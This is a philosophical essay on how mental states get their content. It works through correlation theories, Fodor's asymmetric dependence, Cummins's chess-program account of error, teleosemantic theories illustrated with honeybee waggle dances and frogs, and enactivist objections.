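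Dark shapes needn't be the only perfect correlate of the monkey's call, either. As with the fuel gauge, there are steps in between, and the call may correlate just as perfectly with the pattern of light on the monkey's retina or the nerve impulses that follow. Dretske's theory allows the call to carry information about all of these at once, because he held that a signal never has just one informational content. If the sound reaching my ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it isn't a circle. This is fine for a theory of information, but it doesn't determine which of the many correlates is the target. The same problem arises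 when someone finds that a unit in a neural network correlates with some feature of its input.

Mistakes also show the difficulty. Suppose that cows normally cause a certain inner state in an animal, but that horses cause it too on dark nights. The state correlates only imperfectly with cows, but perfectly with things that are either cows or horses on a dark night. A theory based on correlation therefore implies that the state means *cow or horse on a dark night*, and that the animal is right in both cases. We would like to say instead that the state means *cow* and that the animal sometimes mistakes a horse for a cow. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and it arises for any mistake that has a regular cause. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man who thinks he sees his mother at the corner when it is somebody else. On such a theory, he has correctly identified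 "mother or other".

Content could instead depend on what causes the state in good conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are good without mentioning what the state represents. In daylight and at close range, only cows cause the "cow" state, but daylight is bad for recognising stars. Nor can we define good conditions as those in which perception works normally, since normal perception causes some mistakes. For example, when dark and light patterns lie close together, people see two patches of the same purple as different shades. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard explanation that the visual system pools signals from neighbouring cells in the retina, which usually reduces error but in this case causes it.

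Another objection in the same article concerns the comparison with idealised laws in physics. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the assumption that various small effects don't matter. Physicists stop applying the law when the pressure is too high for this to be true. But a theorist who appeals to good conditions wants the "cow" state to keep its daylight content on dark nights, when the idealisation fails. This objection seems weaker to me than the circularity objection, because a state might keep a content it acquired elsewhere, as a word does. The theorist then has to explain how it keeps that content, though.

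Dretske proposed that learning fixes a state's content. While a child is learning to recognise cows, a teacher corrects her until only cows cause a particular mental state. If anything else causes that state later, she has made a mistake. Fodor and others objected that no clear line separates learning from what comes after. They also argued that if a horse on a dark night would have caused the state during the lessons, then the state was already connected with both cows and horses on dark nights, even if no teacher happened to bring such a horse. The proposal also excludes innate representations. Later theories, including Dretske's own, use the function that a state gets from selection or learning to determine which of its correlates it represents.

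### Fodor's repair

Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to learning or function. He assumed, as *Covariance II* explains, that mental representations are symbols like those of a language, so he needed an account of what makes a symbol mean what it does. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he proposed to look at how the connections between a symbol and its causes depend on one another. Cows cause the "cow" symbol, and so do horses on dark nights, but Fodor thought that the horse connection depends on the cow connection and not the other way round. If cows didn't cause the symbol, horses wouldn't either, since they cause it only by being mistaken for cows. But if horses stopped causing it, perhaps because the perceiver's night vision improved, cows would still cause it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a symbol means the thing whose connection with it doesn't depend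 on the others.

This ingenious repair makes error possible without a special period or special conditions, using only causes and claims about what would happen if they changed. It also offers an attractive explanation of why some uses of a symbol are mistakes, namely that false uses depend on true ones but not vice versa.

The main objection is that the asymmetry is hard to explain without assuming the content it is meant to explain. If we already know that the symbol means *cow*, we can easily see why the horse connection should depend on the cow connection. The animal is trying to detect cows, and a horse can set off the symbol only by passing for one. But suppose we know only the causal facts. The animal has a mechanism that responds to a certain outline, which cows have in daylight and horses seem to have in the dark. If we disable the mechanism, both connections fail. If cows had a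 different shape, the cow connection would fail, but horses on dark nights would still cause the symbol. So the horse connection depends on the cow connection only if we imagine the cow connection breaking in certain ways, and it isn't clear what makes those the right ways to imagine it.

Fodor answered that his theory needs the asymmetric dependence to hold but doesn't need to say why it holds, so the theory isn't formally circular. For human words, a plausible explanation is that people intend to use "cow" for cows and would stop using it for horses if they learned of their mistake. But this explanation relies on intentions, which already have content. No such explanation is available for an animal with a simple detector, and the example of the outline suggests that the asymmetry may not hold at all. Fodor's condition might then correctly describe symbols that have a definite meaning without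 explaining how they came to have it.

### The chess program's mistake

Cummins wrote that he was tired of the disjunction problem and would begin with a theory of error instead. In his main example, a chess program rejects a good king move, and so concedes a draw, because its look-ahead routine represents a stalemate instead of the position that would actually arise three moves ahead.

The position after the three moves is the target because of the job the description does at that point in the program. A programmer might define a variable called POSITION_AFTER_M, where M is the series of moves. Whenever another routine looks up this variable, the program treats whatever is stored there as the position after M. Cummins calls a mechanism with the job of representing some particular thing an "intender". The intender and the state of the game together determine the target, regardless of which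 description the program stores.

The same description, with the same content, would be correct if the program stored it in a variable for the current position during a game that had actually reached that stalemate. Cummins makes the same point about Pavlov's dog, which represents food when it hears a bell. That isn't a mistake if the mechanism's job is to represent what is coming next, but it would be if the job were to represent the sound the dog is hearing.

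A representation can be true and still be an error. In one of Cummins's examples, a student has learned, correctly, that letters are easier to recognise in words than on their own. But they are also easier to recognise in pronounceable strings that aren't words, and an exam question asks for the best description of the whole effect. The student chooses the statement about words and gets the question wrong, because her target was the best description.

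Cummins treats error as a mismatch between target and content, which is possible only if the two can vary independently. He infers that whatever fixes the target cannot also fix the content. He concludes that we need one theory of what representations mean, another of what they are used to represent, and a third of how content and target combine in a belief.

If Cummins is right, theories that derive content from correct use have a serious problem. They say that a state's content is its target on the occasions when it is used correctly, and then try to specify those occasions in terms of causes or benefits. He thinks no such condition can guarantee that content and target match without ruling out errors that a theory of content needs to allow.

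### One function for the type, one target for each use

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion is stronger than they support. Two things with a common source can still vary independently, as long as something else affects at least one of them. The chess program is an example. Its design determines how a description stands for a position and what the look-ahead routine is for. The moves under consideration then determine the target, and the calculation determines which description the program builds. Because the moves and the calculation can vary, target and content can vary independently, even though both depend on the same design.

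This suggests a reply for theories that use function. A type of state, such as a kind of alarm call, might have the function of accompanying predators, and this function could give it the content that there is a predator here now. The circumstances of each call then fix its target, which is the state of affairs around the caller at that moment. A call made on Tuesday, when there is a leopard in the tree, is correct. The same call made on Wednesday, when there is only a shadow, has the same content but misses its target. The function helps to fix both the content and the target, but the world can change while the content stays the same.

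Cummins comes close to allowing that the function of a type of representation can help fix both target and content. He accepts that a type may have a function connected with its content, and insists only that using it on a given occasion has a different function. He also criticises Dretske's later definition of misrepresentation for assigning functions to types, when only particular uses have targets. That is a reason to distinguish types from uses, but no reason to deny that a type's function can help fix both. His premises do establish that the *complete* set of facts that fixes the target can't be the same as the complete set that fixes the content.

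Cummins has two further objections that the reply has to meet. The first is that useful applications of a representation include false ones. If a jumpy mouse does better than a careful one, its false alarms are part of a successful policy, so a theory based on success may be unable to count them as errors. The alarm calculation suggests a reasonable answer. The monkeys benefit from the alarm because of the 95 calls that coincide with predators, and the other 990 are losses that come with having it. Cummins makes the same point about the crow when he says that a mouse that takes it for a hawk loses only time and energy. So a theorist can base the function on the calls that produced the benefit, although she still has to say why it concerns predators and not dark shapes that happen to be predators.

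The second objection, which is harder to answer, concerns errors that a system can't avoid because it lacks the means to represent its target correctly. Cummins calls these forced errors. If human vision can construct only Euclidean images, as Kant is often taken to have held, and physical space isn't quite Euclidean, then every visual representation of space is slightly wrong. A theory that gets content from past cases of correct use seems to have no such cases to draw on here.

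Content can come from a rule that covers a whole system of representations, so not every representation needs its own history. In Shea's example, a waggle dance at 84 degrees would have a definite content even if no bee had ever performed it, because the general rule for angles covers it. But this doesn't help if the whole system is slightly inaccurate. The theorist can say that the past cases were accurate enough to guide action, and that the simplest rule that fits them is Euclidean. She then needs to explain why the content isn't the slightly curved space that was really there. I don't think the objection defeats her, but it shows that function has to do more than pick out whatever was present when action succeeded.

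Cummins's own view has at least as much difficulty. He holds that a representation's content depends on its structure alone, and that it represents everything with the same structure. Millikan objects that a structure stands for nothing definite without a rule for reading it. If we cannot appeal to how the program is designed to read its description, nothing makes that description one of the stalemate in particular. She also finds it odd that, on Cummins's view, a description could be correct even if it was upside down for the routine that had to use it and made that routine break down. A rule for reading would solve both problems, but the natural place to look for it is the design that also gives the routine its job, which brings back the common source that Cummins wanted to exclude.

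Even if his argument succeeded, it probably would not support a split between tracking and thinking. To be wrong, the fuel gauge and the driver's belief each need both a target and a content. The argument would therefore show that each case involves two relations, not that gauges involve one and beliefs another. Cummins (1992) suggested in an earlier paper, *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, that a state's role in thinking may be a plausible account of its target, though not of what it represents. If so, the driver's reasoning about whether to stop for petrol would help determine which question her belief answers, and something else would determine the answer it gives.

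Cummins observes that many detectors just "light up" when their targets are present, so the same light could signal smoke in one device and an intruder in another. The light by itself conveys little more than "yes", and nearly everything else comes from what the device is supposed to detect. The chess program's description, by contrast, specifies where each piece stands, whichever routine uses it.

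## The case for one notion based on function

A simple detector's state gets most of its content from what the detector is supposed to detect. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that use function to explain what a detector is supposed to detect. It offers the strongest case that a single relation both makes a state true and explains why acting on that state succeeds.

Vervet monkeys climb trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. The philosopher David Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* that these responses determine what the calls represent. A call is true when the monkeys' response to it would help them survive. Climbing a tree helps when a leopard is near, so the call that sends monkeys up trees represents a leopard.

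In these theories, a thing's function is the effect that led selection to favour it. Kidneys have the function of filtering waste from the blood because filtering waste kept animals with kidneys alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most proponents also accept natural processes of selection other than evolution, of which learning is the most important.

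When the monkeys escape a nearby leopard by climbing, they succeed because the call corresponds to a leopard. The same correspondence makes the call true. When there is no leopard, its absence makes the call false and the climb a waste of effort. So a theorist who has explained why the monkeys' response works has also explained what makes the call true or false, and doesn't need a second relation.

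Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, states the standard theory more exactly. A state of type R represents a condition C if it meets three requirements:

- R passes between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of such states.
- The producer has the function of producing R when C obtains.
- C is the condition, specific to R, that explains why the consumer's response to R succeeded in the past.

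The words "specific to R" matter because success always depends on many things. The monkeys also needed air, but they needed it whatever they did, so the leopard call doesn't represent air. The theory also has an answer to the problem of dark shapes. Even if every dark shape overhead set off a monkey's alarm, fleeing only helped when the shape was a predator.

### The honeybee's code

Millikan's favourite example is the honeybee. A bee that has found good flowers returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb. She walks straight ahead while shaking her abdomen, circles back to her starting point and repeats the run. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, as seen from the hive. If the sun is due south and she runs 40 degrees right of vertical, the flowers are 40 degrees to the right of the sun, roughly south-west. If the sun later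 moves 60 degrees west, a bee that has visited the same flowers must run 20 degrees left of vertical.

The duration of each run corresponds to distance. Kohl and Rutschmann (2021), in *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions*, trained bees to feeders along a straight forest road in Germany and filmed their dances. They analysed 56 dances, each by a different bee. The average run lasted 0.41 seconds when the feeder was 100 metres away and 2.20 seconds when it was 1.7 kilometres away. For a distance of *d* kilometres, the curve that fitted best gives a duration in seconds of:

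t = 0.199 + 2.98 · (1 − e^(−0.672*d*))

By this formula, a run of one second corresponds to about 470 metres. An extra second of waggling corresponds to roughly 700 more metres for distances up to about a kilometre, and to about 1.5 more kilometres for longer distances.

The producer in this system is the dancer and the consumer is the bee that follows her, or more precisely a mechanism inside each. They belong to the same colony, so they share evolutionary interests, and selection has fitted the dancing and the following to each other. In the past, bees that followed a dance found nectar when it was at the distance and in the direction that the code assigns to that dance. The dance's truth condition is therefore that there is nectar at that distance and in that direction from the hive.

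As Mann and Pain explain, this code is the mapping that dances are supposed to fit, given how the bees that follow them behave. It differs from a correlation, which summarises how dances and nectar actually go together, including all the dances that go wrong. Dancing and following together generate the code, so Millikan does not need to start with a correlation and then turn it into a truth condition.

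Experiments that moved the recruits show that they follow the code. Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, describe radar studies in which researchers caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance and released them elsewhere, some more than 300 metres away. Most still flew roughly the direction and distance that would have taken them from the hive to the food, so they arrived at the wrong place. The dance was true, but the flight failed because it began in the wrong place. This is why the theory defines content by success in the normal way, not on every occasion.

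Dances are also inexact. At 1.7 kilometres, the durations that Kohl and Rutschmann measured had a standard deviation of 0.19 seconds, which corresponds to almost 300 metres. Schürch, in the *Proceedings of the 2019 American Bee Research Conference*, compared a calibration based on 859 dances by 85 bees with an earlier one and found that individual bees varied so much that the difference between the calibrations didn't matter biologically. A dance, like a map, can be more or less accurate. How accurate it must be to count as true could depend on how close a recruit has to get before it can find the flowers by sight or smell.

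### How a dance can be false

Bees judge how far they have flown largely by how much scenery passes their eyes. In *Honeybee dances communicate distances measured by optic flow*, Esch, Zhang and colleagues had bees collect food in a short, narrow tunnel, where the close walls made far more scenery pass their eyes than in the open. Notre Dame Magazine describes one version in which the feeder was 11 metres from the hive, but the bees danced for about 70 metres. Recruits then flew about 70 metres and found nothing.

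On Millikan's theory, these dances were false. They closely matched the amount of image motion in the tunnel, but recruits need to know where the nectar is, and it was not 70 metres away. Egelhaaf and Lindemann report that bees that know the area did not rely on the image motion in a tunnel, and *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* proposes that they use landmarks.

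A dance can also be true by accident. Suppose a patch of clover happens to be growing 70 metres from the hive, in the direction the misled bees indicated. Recruits would find nectar, and the dance would be true because the code relates it to a place with nectar. But it would not have been produced in the way that normally makes dances true. Mann and Pain consider it a strength of Millikan's theory that it can distinguish such lucky successes from normal ones. In both cases the same correspondence makes the dance true and explains why the flight succeeds. The cases differ only in how the correspondence came about.

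### Other places to look for the function

On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. The tunnel dances are a difficult case for this theory. The bees' visual system responded to image motion exactly as it had evolved to, so perhaps the dances were true reports of image motion. A defender can reply that bees respond to image motion as a way of responding to distance, and not the other way round, so the dances represent distance. That reply is plausible, but it relies on what measuring image motion is useful for, so it moves back towards an account based on the consumer.

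In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that a state's content depends on the learning that gave the state its role. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains the theory by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a bird snaps up an insect, one cause is the inner state that triggers the movement. A second cause explains why that state is connected to that movement. For Dretske, the second cause is that the state indicated something while the bird was learning, and what it indicated is its content.

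Buckner argues that this theory faces a dilemma. If a state must correlate perfectly with something during learning to indicate it, the content is fairly definite, but animals hardly ever learn from perfect signals. If an imperfect correlation is enough, the bird's state may have indicated houseflies, flies in general, prey and small dark moving specks, all to different degrees. Each of these was correlated with reward to some extent, so the history of rewards doesn't determine which one the state represents.

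Shea's 2018 theory starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces in a range of circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to maintain. He then asks which relations between the system's inner states and the world directly explain how it achieves those outcomes. The relation may be a correlation, as when a cell fires more often in the presence of food, or a correspondence of structure, as when an animal finds its way home using cells whose connections match the layout of the places they stand for. Even a strong correlation doesn't contribute to content if it plays no part in achieving the outcome.

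Buckner's own theory defines a state's content by how the state would be revised in the future. The content is the property that error correction would probably lead the state to indicate better, if it were revised at all. The theory applies to animals that constantly predict what they will sense next and revise their representations when the predictions fail. His model is a simple neural network that Gluck and Myers proposed as an account of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The network learns to predict its own future input. Because its middle layer is too small to memorise everything, it has to group together patterns that predict the same outcomes. Over time, these groups tend to correspond to properties that occur together in the world.

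When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. If what she could already distinguish determined the content of her thought, that content might have been "cat or tiger", and she would have been right. Buckner says she was thinking of cats, because she was on course to learn the difference. Correcting such a mistake doesn't require knowing the future. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and their absence is already evidence of a mistake.

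### The frog and the pellet

A frog will snap at a small dark pellet moving past it as readily as at a fly. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual signal is then false, since snapping helped its ancestors only when they caught food. Neander takes the signal to represent something small, dark and moving, so on her theory the signal is true of the pellet. Shea's theory most naturally agrees with Millikan's here, because the signal's correlation with food explains how snapping keeps the frog alive. Dretske's theory applies only if the frog learned to snap. Buckner denies that the frog has the kind of content his theory describes, because he doesn't think an animal can be aiming at flies if it cannot learn from its mistakes and would go on snapping at pellets forever.

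The disagreement affects the argument for a single relation. If the signal represents only something small, dark and moving, it can be true while the frog fills its stomach with pellets. Its truth then doesn't explain why snapping succeeds, because success also requires food. So the argument needs the richer content that Millikan proposes. But Neander's proposal is a natural way to describe what the frog's visual cells do, and someone who wants to explain how frogs see may have good reason to prefer it. If both descriptions are useful for different purposes, even contents based on function divide into two kinds.

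Philosophers have long tried to settle which content is the right one, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts. Bergman proposes instead that we accept that some representations have no definite content, much as the word "bald" has no exact number of hairs at which it stops applying. This seems reasonable for frogs, whose signal doesn't have to represent either "fly" or "small dark thing" in particular. But it weakens the unifying argument in cases like the pellet, where the signal is true on one possible content and false on another. Bergman argues that beliefs needn't be indefinite in the same way.

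### A creature with no history

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of a hive of honeybees. The example is adapted from one by Donald Davidson, in which lightning copies a man. The new bees would dance, and recruits would follow the dances to nectar. But the bees have no ancestors, and neither selection nor learning has shaped them, so on the standard theory their dances have no functions and are neither true nor false.

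This is not obviously wrong, since our intuitions about such strange cases may be unreliable. But the copied hive raises a more specific problem for the single-notion view. When a recruit in that hive finds nectar, it succeeds because the dance corresponded to the nectar's location, just as in an ordinary hive. The correspondence explains the success even though, according to the theory, the dance represented nothing. So the relation that explains individual successes is not quite representation, which also requires a history.

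A defender can accept this. She claims that a correspondence makes a state true as well as useful when it has a function, not that every useful correspondence is a representation. The history sets the standard a dance has to meet and explains why bees have such a system. There is still only one relation, because the history does not connect the dance to anything other than the nectar.

Other theories make it easier for the copied bees' states to have content. On Shea's, a creature's behaviour can acquire task functions by helping that creature to survive, so the bees' dances could begin to have content once the bees had been feeding themselves for a while. Buckner's theory may not give their states content immediately, even if they can correct errors. His theory makes content depend on what would happen next, but he defines it by error correction that is "properly functioning" and builds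 it out of simpler contents that come from evolution and basic learning. Unless he can explain both proper functioning and these simpler contents without appealing to the past, a newly formed creature would lack what it needs to have forward-looking contents.

### False beliefs that help

Natural selection may have given people a tendency to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't be hurt. The belief stops them flinching whether or not it is true. This is a problem for the theory that functions determine content, which seems to rule out a belief that has the function of being false. On a crude version of the theory, the belief's truth condition would include cases in which the believer gets hurt.

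Papineau answers this objection in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* by considering how beliefs work with desires. A desire is satisfied by the result it has the function of bringing about. A belief's normal function is to guide action so that it satisfies whatever desires the person has, rather than to produce a particular result of its own. Its truth condition is the circumstance in which actions based on it would satisfy those desires. The belief that one won't be hurt also has the special function of preventing flinching, but Papineau excludes special functions when determining content.

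His example is Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unscratched than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be injured, he may join the fight, and this may serve natural selection better than running away. But if he is wounded, he doesn't get what he wanted most. The belief would have had to be true for his desire to be satisfied.

Papineau has a good reason, beyond convenience, for basing content on a belief's normal function rather than its special one. The special function depends on the normal one, and not the other way round. Cuthbert's false belief gets him into the fight only because beliefs ordinarily steer people towards what they want. If believing that one was safe had no such effect, it would be useless for overcoming fear.

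This reply works for creatures that have both beliefs and desires. A frog's signal doesn't combine with a variety of desires, so for frogs the theory has to directly connect truth with catching food. In both cases, a state is true in the conditions that make its use succeed. But success for people means getting what they want, while for frogs it means getting something they need. A person can want things that do her no biological good, so her beliefs have a standard that her ancestors' survival does not supply by itself.

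### Thoughts about matters no ancestor met

A dance that no bee has performed before still has content, because the code covers it. Artiga points out that his own simple statement of the theory doesn't allow for this, since that dance has no past successes to explain. The usual solution is to say that selection favoured the whole code rather than each dance separately.

Learning extends this further. Papineau holds that a person's beliefs can acquire functions within her own lifetime, so she can have beliefs about motorways or credit cards even if her ancestors never encountered them. Animals can learn about unfamiliar things too. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner let ravens watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, which the ravens could then steal. When the ravens later hid their own food near an open peephole, while a recording of another raven played next door, they behaved as they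 did when another bird was watching. They could not see any bird or where it was looking. Buckner concludes that they represented being seen, and that they had learned to connect peepholes with it. Some researchers still doubt this interpretation, but it shows how a state can represent more than the cues that first trained it.

Even this explanation doesn't cover some thoughts. One example is the thought that an even number of bees left a certain hive on a certain morning a million years ago. It is true or false, but nobody has ever succeeded at anything because it was true, and no error signal will ever correct it. For the kind of content he describes, Buckner doesn't want to attribute contents that go beyond what an agent could eventually learn to distinguish. For more complex thoughts, he suggests another kind of content that depends on language and other people.

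The best answer available to teleosemantics is that the thought is made of parts, such as concepts of bees, of numbers and of the past, which people use successfully in other thoughts. Rules for combining these parts then determine what the thought means, as the code determines what a dance means. Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, similarly explains thoughts about things that don't exist by the brain's ability to recombine representations while keeping track of how far the result departs from its picture of the world. The analogy with bees is limited, because all dances, old and new, are about where to find food, and recruits can test a new one by flying there, while thoughts about the distant past may have no such use. If function explains the content of these thoughts, it does so only through their parts, and the whole thought needn't track anything.

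### A useful state can seldom be true

On the standard theory, a state has content only if its consumer has succeeded because the state was true, but this needn't have happened often. Sperm have the function of fertilising an egg, although hardly any do. Alarms can also have a function they rarely fulfil. Some monkeys, for example, do well to heed a call that is right only about 9% of the time.

We can calculate how unreliable such a call can be. Suppose that ignoring a real predator does *L* units of harm, that fleeing from nothing does *c* units, and that fleeing in time does none. If a call is true with probability *p*, monkeys that flee suffer (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and monkeys that ignore the call suffer *pL*. Fleeing is better whenever:

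p > c / (c + L)

If a missed predator is 100 times as bad as a needless flight, a call is worth heeding if it is true at least 1% of the time. Selection could then maintain the response to a call that was false 98 times out of 100. The call would still represent a predator, because fleeing helped only in the other two cases.

This is a serious difficulty if the single relation is meant to explain reliable tracking. Two groups of monkeys might have calls with the same content, even though one group's calls were right 9% of the time and the other's 90%. The shared content can't explain this difference, so we would need to look at the monkeys' eyesight, the light in the forest and how common predators are. Similarly, the code explains why recruits find nectar when a dance is true, but to explain how often dances are true, we have to look at how bees measure distance.

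The difficulty does not affect the claim that a state's truth explains individual successes. If a monkey escapes a leopard because a call was true, the call's truth explains the escape whether most calls are true or most are false. Papineau and Millikan can therefore say that their relation explains why acting on a true state is beneficial, and that a further causal explanation covers how often states are true. But if so, the relation that gives a state its content explains only part of tracking, because tracking also includes how the state comes to vary with its target.

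### Shea's information requirement

In 2007 Shea proposed adding this missing part to the conditions for content. As Artiga reports, he called the result infotel-semantics. It retains the requirement that C explains why the consumer's behaviour succeeded, and it also requires R to carry information about C. Shea's definition of information is weak. R carries the information that C obtains if, within some region of space and time and for a common natural reason:

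chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

Carrying this information must also help to explain why the system exists today. The requirement excludes some cases that the standard theory might admit. Suppose that monkeys call at random, and their neighbours flee whenever they hear a call. If predators are present a fifth of the time, fleeing at random may be much better than never fleeing, because some of the calls coincide with predators. On Shea's theory, the calls don't represent predators, because a predator is no more likely after a call than after silence. A theorist who looked only at the consumer might say that they do.

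But the alarm in the earlier calculation easily meets Shea's requirement, even though it is usually false. The requirement therefore guarantees that a state depends to some extent on its target, but it doesn't guarantee that the state is reliable or explain how reliable it is. Shea could require a higher probability, but if the threshold were high enough to ensure that most calls were true, useful alarms that are usually false would have no content.

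Artiga doubts that such weak information can explain success. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* fly towards the flashes of females, but predatory fireflies of another species imitate these flashes and eat the males that respond. A flash therefore raises both the probability of a mate and the probability of a predator. Moreover, a false signal belongs to the same type as a true one and carries the same information in Shea's sense, so the information can't explain why the true one succeeds.

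The second point is correct, but it may use information to explain what correspondence already explains. The male that finds a mate succeeds because his brain state corresponds to a real female. The statistical connection between flashes and females explains why such successes happen more often than they would if he flew at random. The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns one flight and the second concerns the general pattern, but they need to be kept separate. Mann measures the information in bee dances by how much they raise recruits' chances of finding food. That measure is sensible for biologists, but it makes success part of what information is, whereas Shea wants information to be independent of success.

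Artiga also objects that a new dance can't correlate with anything, especially if a bee performs it only once, when there is no nectar. On Shea's definition, the dance would then have no content. The natural reply is to apply the correlation requirement to the code as a whole. In Kohl and Rutschmann's experiment, the durations their curve predicted from distance had a correlation of about 0.95 with the durations they observed. That relationship also covers distances that fall between those of their feeders, so a bee that danced for one of these intermediate distances would be using an informative code even if no bee had danced for it before.

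With this amendment, Shea's theory can still describe a single representation relation. A dance represents the nectar only if it is useful because of that nectar and also depends on where that same nectar is. The theory would involve two relations only if a dance could represent one thing by being useful and another by carrying information.

The requirement is much harder to extend to all thoughts. The thought about the number of bees a million years ago carries no information about that number, because a person is no more likely to have the thought if the number was even than if it was odd. If every representation must carry information about its truth condition, this thought has no content. If only simple signals must do so, signals and thoughts count as representations for different reasons. Artiga expects Shea's theory to lead to such a split, which most supporters of teleosemantics reject.

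The requirement could instead apply to the parts of a thought. A person's concept of a bee may depend on bees, and she may have acquired her concept of an even number by dividing things into pairs, even if her whole thought depends on neither. This would fit the layered view, on which tracking supplies the simplest contents and the rules for combining them determine what would make a complete thought true. However, the bee's dance carries information about the location that makes it true or false, and most of what people can think is not connected in this way to what would make it true.

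## Directedness without truth conditions

Millikan, Neander and Shea disagree about what a frog's visual signal represents, but they all think it can be true or false. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny this. They agree that natural selection has set frogs up to respond to flies, and that a frog fails when it snaps at a shadow. But in their view the frog doesn't take the shadow to be a fly, or take anything to be any way. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they call this simple kind of directedness "Ur-intentionality". Their theory of it, "teleosemiotics", keeps the functions that teleosemantics relies on but drops the truth conditions.

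They describe the frog as "targeting" the fly. They use "target" for anything an animal responds to because of its evolution or learning, and nothing inside the animal has to fit it. Cummins uses the word differently, for what a representation is supposed to fit.

The view covers much more than frogs. As Thompson (2018) explains in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin count all cognition as "basic" unless it involves public language or other shared symbols, and they think plenty of human cognition is basic. A woman who catches a falling cup, for example, may target the cup without thinking anything about it. Her state has content only if she takes things to be a way they might not be, as when she thinks the cup is cracked. This is a split view, on which directedness comes from selection and learning, and truth-evaluable content comes from social practices.

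### The hard problem of content

The "hard problem of content" is Hutto and Myin's name for the difficulty of explaining how anything comes to be true or false by using only what the natural sciences already recognise. Their argument that teleosemantics doesn't solve it goes roughly like this:

1. A state doesn't have content just because it covaries with something.
2. If selection favours a state because it covaries with something, the state acquires the job of guiding responses to that thing. It doesn't acquire the job of saying how things are.
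3. Selection can't settle under which description a state represents a thing.
4. A state with content must represent a thing under some description, and must be true or false.

So covariation and selection together don't produce content.

Few people would dispute the first premise, since tree rings covary with a tree's age but can't be mistaken about it. The argument depends mostly on the second. Hutto and Myin allow that a frog catches a fly because its inner state corresponds to something in the world. But if the correspondence explains the catch, they see no need to add that the state is true. They also think that truth involves a different kind of standard. In a phrase they take from Huw Price, language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves", which a frog does not do.

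They rely on Fodor for the third premise. The frog catches something that is at once a fly, a small dark moving thing and a piece of food, and it feeds the frog equally well however we describe it. Fodor wrote, in a line that Thompson quotes, that Darwin cares how many flies you eat, "but not what description you eat them under". Goode and Griffiths suggested in 1995 that these descriptions are compatible, so the frog's state could represent its object as small, dark, moving, nutritious and a fly all at once. Hutto and Myin answer that even if we can assign the state a content in some principled way, it doesn't follow that we need one to explain what the frog does.

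### A young bird's song

Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, replied to Hutto and Myin with the example of birdsong. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly, much as a baby babbles, but it slowly gets closer to the song it heard. Deafened birds never learn to reproduce the song. Neurons in a brain region essential for this learning come to respond to the adult's song before the young bird can sing at all. Thomson concludes that the bird stores a template of the song, compares its own singing with the template and uses the difference to improve.

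Myin answered that hearing the adult changes the structure of the young bird's brain, and that these changes affect how it learns later. He thinks covariation and structural correspondence are enough to explain this without any stored content. He called it "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk.

The bird can go wrong in two ways, though, and Myin's answer handles the first better than the second. If the bird sings a note too high, its song fails to match the template. That doesn't make the template false, just as failing to buy something on a shopping list doesn't make the list false. But suppose noise near the nest distorted the template, making it a semitone sharp. The bird may then match its template perfectly and still sing the adult's song a semitone too high. Myin can call the template faulty instead of inaccurate, but that alone isn't enough to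 predict how the bird will sing. If he adds that the template is a semitone higher than the song it should match, he has said everything Thomson means by calling it inaccurate.

Hutto and Myin also see no reason to think that brains or their parts transmit content. They cite Rosa Cao's argument that a single neuron responds only to local regularities and rewards, which evolution has coordinated with events outside the animal, and they extend her argument to all neural activity. This extension is weak, because a whole can do what its parts can't. In a fuel gauge, the variable resistor responds only to the float's movement and the needle responds only to a current, but the gauge still measures how much petrol is in the tank.

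### Three other dividing lines

John Haugeland contrasted working properly as an information carrier with getting things right. Mann and Pain describe his example of a species of bird that eats insects. Most of the poisonous butterflies where it lives are yellow, and the birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow and stops them from attacking. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the mechanism, although butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. If one bird reacted differently from the rest, we could call it abnormal. But all normal birds avoid the stripes, so Haugeland thinks we can't say on biological grounds that the species mistakes them for yellow, only that its detector has a design limitation.

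This is a good objection to theories on which a state represents whatever normally triggers it, but it is less effective against Millikan's. Avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors only when the butterfly was poisonous, so on her theory the birds' state presumably represents poisonous prey. The state is then false whenever an edible striped butterfly triggers it, even if every bird in the species reacts the same way. Haugeland may be right that the birds don't mistake the stripes for *yellow*, but the whole species can still be regularly wrong about which butterflies are safe to eat.

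Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), distinguishes sensory registration from perception. Some organisms turn towards light because one side of their body is more brightly lit. They register light, and Burge thinks biology can explain this without mentioning accuracy. Perception begins with perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. When a man five metres from an observer walks to ten metres away, his image on her retina shrinks to about half its height, but he doesn't seem to her to shrink. Her visual system has to separate his size from his distance, so its states are about him and can be inaccurate.

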